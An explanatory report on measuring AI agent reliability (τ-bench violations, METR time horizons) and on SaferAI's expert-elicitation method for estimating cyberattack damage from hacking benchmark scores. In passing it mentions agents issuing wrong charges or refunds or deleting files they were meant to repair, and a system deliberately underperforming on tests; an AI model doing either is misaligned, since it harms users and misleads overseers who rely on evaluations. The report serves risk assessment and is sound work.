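The newest models committed far fewer violations on τ-bench, and severe ones were rare. The most common type was a wrong charge or refund. A language model judged the violations, which adds errors, and the test is small, with 26 tasks attempted five times each. If an agent committed no severe violation in all 130 runs, the rule of three would put the upper confidence bound on its rate of severe violations at 2.3% per task. But five attempts at the same task are hardly independent, and counting only the 26 tasks raises the bound to 11%.

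How much that matters depends on how the agent is used. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks may be useful to someone who reviews its work, but unacceptable if its output takes effect directly.

### What time horizons reveal about high reliability

The best-known measure of AI agents' progress is the 50% time horizon, introduced by Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) at METR. It is the length of task that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. Length is the time a human expert needs, so the horizon measures difficulty and doesn't mean that an agent works alone for that long. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's tasks, which mostly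 involve software, the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

So the best agent still fails half the time on 27-hour tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how to get figures for other success rates. METR fits a logistic curve, in which the log-odds of success fall linearly with the logarithm of task length, and reads off the task length at the chosen success rate. It publishes horizons for 50% and 80% success.

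Suppose the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, or 5.4 hours. Extending the curve to higher reliability then gives a 99% horizon of about eight minutes and a 99.9% horizon of about half a minute. On these assumptions, and if every failure is dangerous, an agent that can do half of all 27-hour tasks reaches the reliability of a SIL 2 function only on tasks that take a person a few minutes. The result is very sensitive to the ratio between the 80% and 50% horizons. The 99% horizon would be 16 minutes if the ratio were a quarter, and four minutes if it were a sixth.

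METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, for good reasons. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. By the rule of three, showing 99% reliability at a given length takes about 300 tasks of that length without a failure. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% horizons have. But those two trends are weaker evidence than they look, because the 80% figure isn't a fully independent estimate. METR (2026) explains in a note on the method's limitations that the curve has only two parameters, so better results on very hard tasks can even lower the 80% figure.

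The curve is especially doubtful for short tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming a straight line. Among tasks that take humans about two to 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the AI systems. All three of the 99% horizons calculated above fall in this range. Giving an agent a three-minute task instead of a 20-minute one might therefore improve reliability much less than the logistic curve implies.

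The horizons are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human completion times, if it were as large as the differences between individual people, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

An agent with a 50% success rate can still succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Users could rely on the agent for the first group if they could identify those tasks in advance. Rabanser and colleagues' finding on discrimination matters here because, on GAIA, the agents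 themselves had become no better at telling their successes from their failures. Running a task several times would expose many of the mixed cases but not the consistent failures.

AI agents do worse at real work than on automatically marked tests. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents at OpenAI finished 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help, and failed on three quarters of complex coding tasks for the software that runs its models. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) calculates that time horizons at 80% success are 33 times as long when extrapolated from METR's data as when OpenAI measured them on its own work. The benchmark figure comes from a different capability index, so the exact ratio is doubtful, but a large gap is plausible. METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than real work and that agents do worse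 on messy ones. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a test by the research group Epoch AI in which none of six models, including the two that lead Epoch's capability index, did real tasks to the standard Epoch expects of employees.

Time horizons are also calculated with all failures treated alike, whether the agent stopped to ask for help or deleted the files it was supposed to repair. Pan and colleagues would count stopping as reliable behaviour if the agent had good reason to stop. To use METR's runs for a failure-rate target, an analyst would have to sort the harmless failures from the dangerous ones, much as NOHARM's specialists did with medical advice.

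## Cyberattack risk estimated from a hacking benchmark

On a hacking benchmark, an AI system's successes are more worrying than its failures, because a system that is better at finding and exploiting software flaws could give a criminal more help. There are too few records of AI-assisted attacks to show how much damage a given score implies, so the research institute SaferAI asks experts to estimate it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the institute's method.

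### Six steps from a score to expected damage

1. Choose scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, target and attack. SaferAI's categories allow 560 combinations, and it keeps a few that are realistic, mostly common in the past, and likely to change with AI.
2. Split each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does.
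3. Estimate each factor without AI, using crime statistics, past cases and expert review.
4. Pick a benchmark as an indicator for each factor. It should be relevant, accepted by researchers and still too hard for the best systems.
5. Ask experts how the score changes each factor. They assume that an AI system reliably solves a certain task and all easier ones, but usually fails at harder ones. They then give a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lies in between. After a discussion, they can revise their answers.
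6. Combine the answers by simulation.

The quantity to be estimated is

> expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

This has the same form as the basic conversion, with attempts as the demands. Uplift is the difference between the results with and without AI.

### Multiplying ranges instead of single numbers

Monte Carlo simulation draws a random value for each factor from its range, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times to show how uncertain the product is. BMW's engineers simulated traffic encounters in a similar way. In the invented example below, each factor has a 5% chance of being below its low value and a 5% chance of being above its high value.

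| Factor | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Probability of success | 2.5% | 5% | 10% |
| Damage per success | $50,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 |

One draw might have 14 attackers making 15 attempts each, with a 4% success rate and $120,000 in damage per success, for a total of $1.0 million, and the next might come to $2.7 million. The middle values multiply to $1 million. If the factors are independent and vary evenly on a logarithmic scale, 90% of draws fall between $250,000 and $4 million. Multiplying the four low values gives $62,500 and multiplying the four high ones gives $16 million, but the factors are rarely all near their low values or all near their high values in the same draw. A few very high draws raise the average to $1.4 million.

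The result also depends on whether errors in the four factors are independent. If one misjudgement, such as underrating the attackers' skill, shifts all four together, the 90% range widens to $62,500–$16 million and the average rises to $4.1 million. SaferAI partly allows for this by taking all the values in a draw from the same expert, so an expert who gives consistently high estimates produces high totals. But it doesn't link the number of attackers to the probability of success, although easier attacks would probably attract more criminals. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this and say their method probably underestimates risk when rare, enormous losses make up much of the damage.

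### The Cybench pilot

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried out the expert questions in a two-hour online workshop. They ranked the 40 hacking puzzles in Cybench by how long the fastest human team took to solve each. The experts considered one step in an attack on a large company, creating malware. They were told that a criminal group succeeds at this step 25% of the time without AI, and estimated how often it would succeed if a given puzzle were the hardest its AI could solve.

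Of the 20 experts invited, 11 accepted and seven answered every question. The organisers excluded two of the seven for misunderstanding the question, which left five estimates for the hardest puzzle. The experts discussed the puzzles in two separate groups, and the table shows the average of each group's final estimates.

| Fastest human solution | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 27% |
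| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% |

Murray and colleagues combine the groups and report a success rate of 30–35% with the AI of the time and 40–65% with AI that could solve all of Cybench.

On the hardest puzzle, estimates within each group differed by at most five percentage points, but the groups were more than 30 points apart. Group A argued that many criminals have limited technical skills, so an AI system that solves hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B thought that real malware development is messier than isolated puzzles and that few criminals know how to use AI well. Because the five estimates cluster this way, they contain little more information than two would. If nothing else in the scenario changed, Group B's figure would increase expected damage by half, while Group A's would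 nearly triple it.

Murray and colleagues would define the scenario more precisely next time and allow more than 15 minutes per puzzle. The experts had asked how well defended the target was, how long the attackers had, and whether the AI solved the puzzle every time or only once. Some experts also felt pushed to raise their estimate each time because the puzzles came in order of difficulty. Murray and colleagues conclude that more puzzles of the same kind wouldn't settle the disagreement. They recommend tests closer to real attacks, such as uplift studies, which compare how well people perform a task with and without AI.

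### Results for nine scenarios

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the full method to nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to state espionage. It used Cybench and BountyBench, a benchmark of real software flaws. The researchers approached 43 experts, and the nine who took part assessed only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, which required 50 estimates from each expert. For the other scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different security experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

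In the ransomware scenario without AI, ten criminal groups each make 200 attempts a year. Of these attempts, 6.4% succeed, and each success costs the victim about $0.8 million, for a total of about $102 million a year. As a check, Murray and colleagues scaled up the ransom payments implied by these figures to all similar criminals and got about $600 million a year, reasonably close to an outside estimate of $813 million for 2024. But the scaling relies on a guess about the number of criminals, and ransoms make up only about a fifth of the damage in the model, with recovery costs making up the rest.

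The next table shows the simulated experts' results for the same scenario with AI.

| AI available to the attackers | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best systems of late 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| Solves the hardest tasks in the model | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The $103 million in the first row is the peak of a lopsided distribution, whereas the $102 million baseline is a product of best guesses, so the $1 million difference doesn't measure how much risk AI adds. SaferAI measures uplift by comparing averages. By that measure, the AI of late 2025 raised the risk in seven of the nine scenarios, and AI able to solve the hardest tasks raised it further. No single factor was the main cause of the increase across scenarios.

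The estimated risk fell for state espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts explained that AI tools might hinder or mislead skilled attackers. However, the way they stated their uncertainty also contributed to the fall. For quantities such as the number of attackers, SaferAI calculates the average as

> (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Suppose the baseline estimate is 10 attackers, with a minimum of 1 and a maximum of 60, which gives an average of 16.8. If a simulated expert then estimates 12 attackers with AI, but gives a range of only 5 to 20, the average falls to 12.2. The modeled risk therefore falls even though the most likely number of attackers has risen. Murray and colleagues noticed that the simulated experts often gave ranges that were too narrow and symmetrical in this way.

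### Whether experts can judge such probabilities

One small test suggests that expert review can catch wrong estimates. Murray and colleagues altered three of the twelve baseline probabilities they sent to a reviewer, who objected to all three. But the test involved only one reviewer, and the probabilities were for attacks without AI, where past cases offer some guidance.

Nobody could check the experts' estimates of uplift in the same way. Murray and colleagues instead checked whether experts gave wider ranges when they disagreed with the group, as they arguably should. The correlation varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. One expert apparently ignored the baseline and gave a figure three times lower.

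The simulated experts' estimates of success probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were up to 70% lower. Human experts also expected much larger increases in total risk than the simulated experts did, sometimes more than ten times as large. The other eight scenarios therefore rely on simulated experts that gave lower figures than humans in the only scenario where the two could be compared.

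Lorenz and Fritz (2026) tested panels of simulated experts further in *Scalable Delphi* by asking them to predict how AI agents would score on three hacking benchmarks. (Fritz also worked on SaferAI's nine scenarios.) Predictions from the two frontier models they used were off by about five or six percentage points on average. But the panellists' plausible ranges contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark, and Lorenz and Fritz warn against treating these ranges as confidence intervals.

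They also repeated both SaferAI expert studies with language models in place of the experts and got similar answers for most questions. The largest differences were on open-ended counts. One difference disappeared after they clarified an ambiguous question, a correction that would take months if people had to be reconvened. But predicting one benchmark score from others is much easier than predicting crime, and agreement between people and language models doesn't show that either is right.

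*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop with 22 experts, describes validation as an open question. Several of its authors work at SaferAI. The paper finds no consensus on the best method, although the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to use "state of the art" risk modelling.

### Puzzles and real attacks

Some factors have little to do with what the benchmarks test. The model uses Cybench to estimate ransom size because some Cybench puzzles involve cryptography, but Murray and colleagues accept that neither benchmark is likely to predict it well. They also had no suitable benchmark for AI's ability to deceive people, yet amateur phishing showed the largest estimated uplift from late-2025 AI. The simulated experts probably based that estimate on prior information about AI-written emails rather than on hacking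 scores.

The method also assumes that a system able to solve one task can solve all the easier ones. OpenAI's Codex, running o3, found the flaws in five BountyBench tasks, which SaferAI had ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty out of 47. To fit this result into the risk model, the researchers treated Codex as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks, although it had solved only two of those.

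SaferAI defends benchmarks as cheap, repeatable and applicable to future systems. Uplift studies cost more and soon become outdated, and nobody could realistically run one on state espionage. These are good practical reasons to use benchmarks, but the experts still have to guess how solving puzzles relates to carrying out attacks, and the pilot's groups disagreed about that.

The model also omits defenders' use of AI and assumes that attackers can get past any safeguards on the AI they use. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes a similar model and calls its total an upper bound because it also leaves out defensive AI. But the total could be too low if another factor is underestimated. The paper treats its success probability for the most sophisticated attacks as a placeholder until experts have assessed that scenario.

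### When a benchmark is saturated

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems solve nearly all of it. In the earlier cases, a perfect score on a representative test still put an upper bound on a system's failure rate, but on a hacking benchmark it only shows a minimum level of ability. A system that can barely solve the hardest task gets the same score as a far stronger one, so the risk model assigns both the same risk.

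Cybench scores rose from 12.5% for GPT-4o in May 2024 to about 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late 2025. At that pace, new systems would have reached 100% during 2026. SaferAI's risk estimate for AI that solves the hardest tasks would then be, at best, a minimum for the risk from later systems.

The obvious remedy is a harder benchmark, but the experts would have to answer all the questions again, which can take up to a month of part-time work for one scenario. Simulated experts could make such updates quick enough if their estimates improve.

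A score can also be too low because testers fail to bring out a system's full ability or because the system deliberately underperforms. Murray and colleagues point out that either problem would lower the estimates in every scenario at once.

### Decisions under a 200-fold range

With the AI of late 2025, the top of the 90% range for ransomware is about 200 times the bottom. This range describes uncertainty about average annual damage, so losses in a single year could vary even more. The estimate could still be enough for a regulator to decide whether the risk from this scenario is acceptable, depending on the limit. It is below a limit of $5 billion a year even at the 95th percentile and above a limit of $5 million even at the 5th, but it wouldn't help much with a limit of $100 million. Even the clear cases depend on the range being wide enough, which is doubtful given how narrow the simulated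 experts' ranges often were.

Murray and colleagues suggest using the numbers to compare risks and set priorities, but advise against basing decisions on the exact values. Comparisons can be more certain than totals. In the invented example, doubling the probability of success doubles the damage in every draw, even though the total is uncertain by a factor of 16. But SaferAI asks experts to estimate each factor's new value instead of how many times larger it becomes, so uncertainty about the baseline also affects the comparison. The falling risk in two scenarios shows that even the direction of a change can be unreliable.

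*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes using Bayesian networks to set risk thresholds, with tests such as Cybench helping to determine whether a model can create new or expert-level attacks. Judging ability this way requires less precision than estimating damage in dollars, but someone still has to decide what level of ability is unacceptable.

SaferAI also makes predictions that others could check. Using one of its models, it predicts that each criminal group will carry out many more ransomware attacks once AI saturates BountyBench, enough for security companies to notice. It also plans to publish predictions before uplift studies take place. These studies would be a clearer test, because crime statistics also reflect changes in defences and in the AI that criminals use. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* suggests replacing guesses about current losses with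 data from insurance claims, victim surveys and data breach records. Incident reports required by the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 should also improve the estimates, according to the paper.
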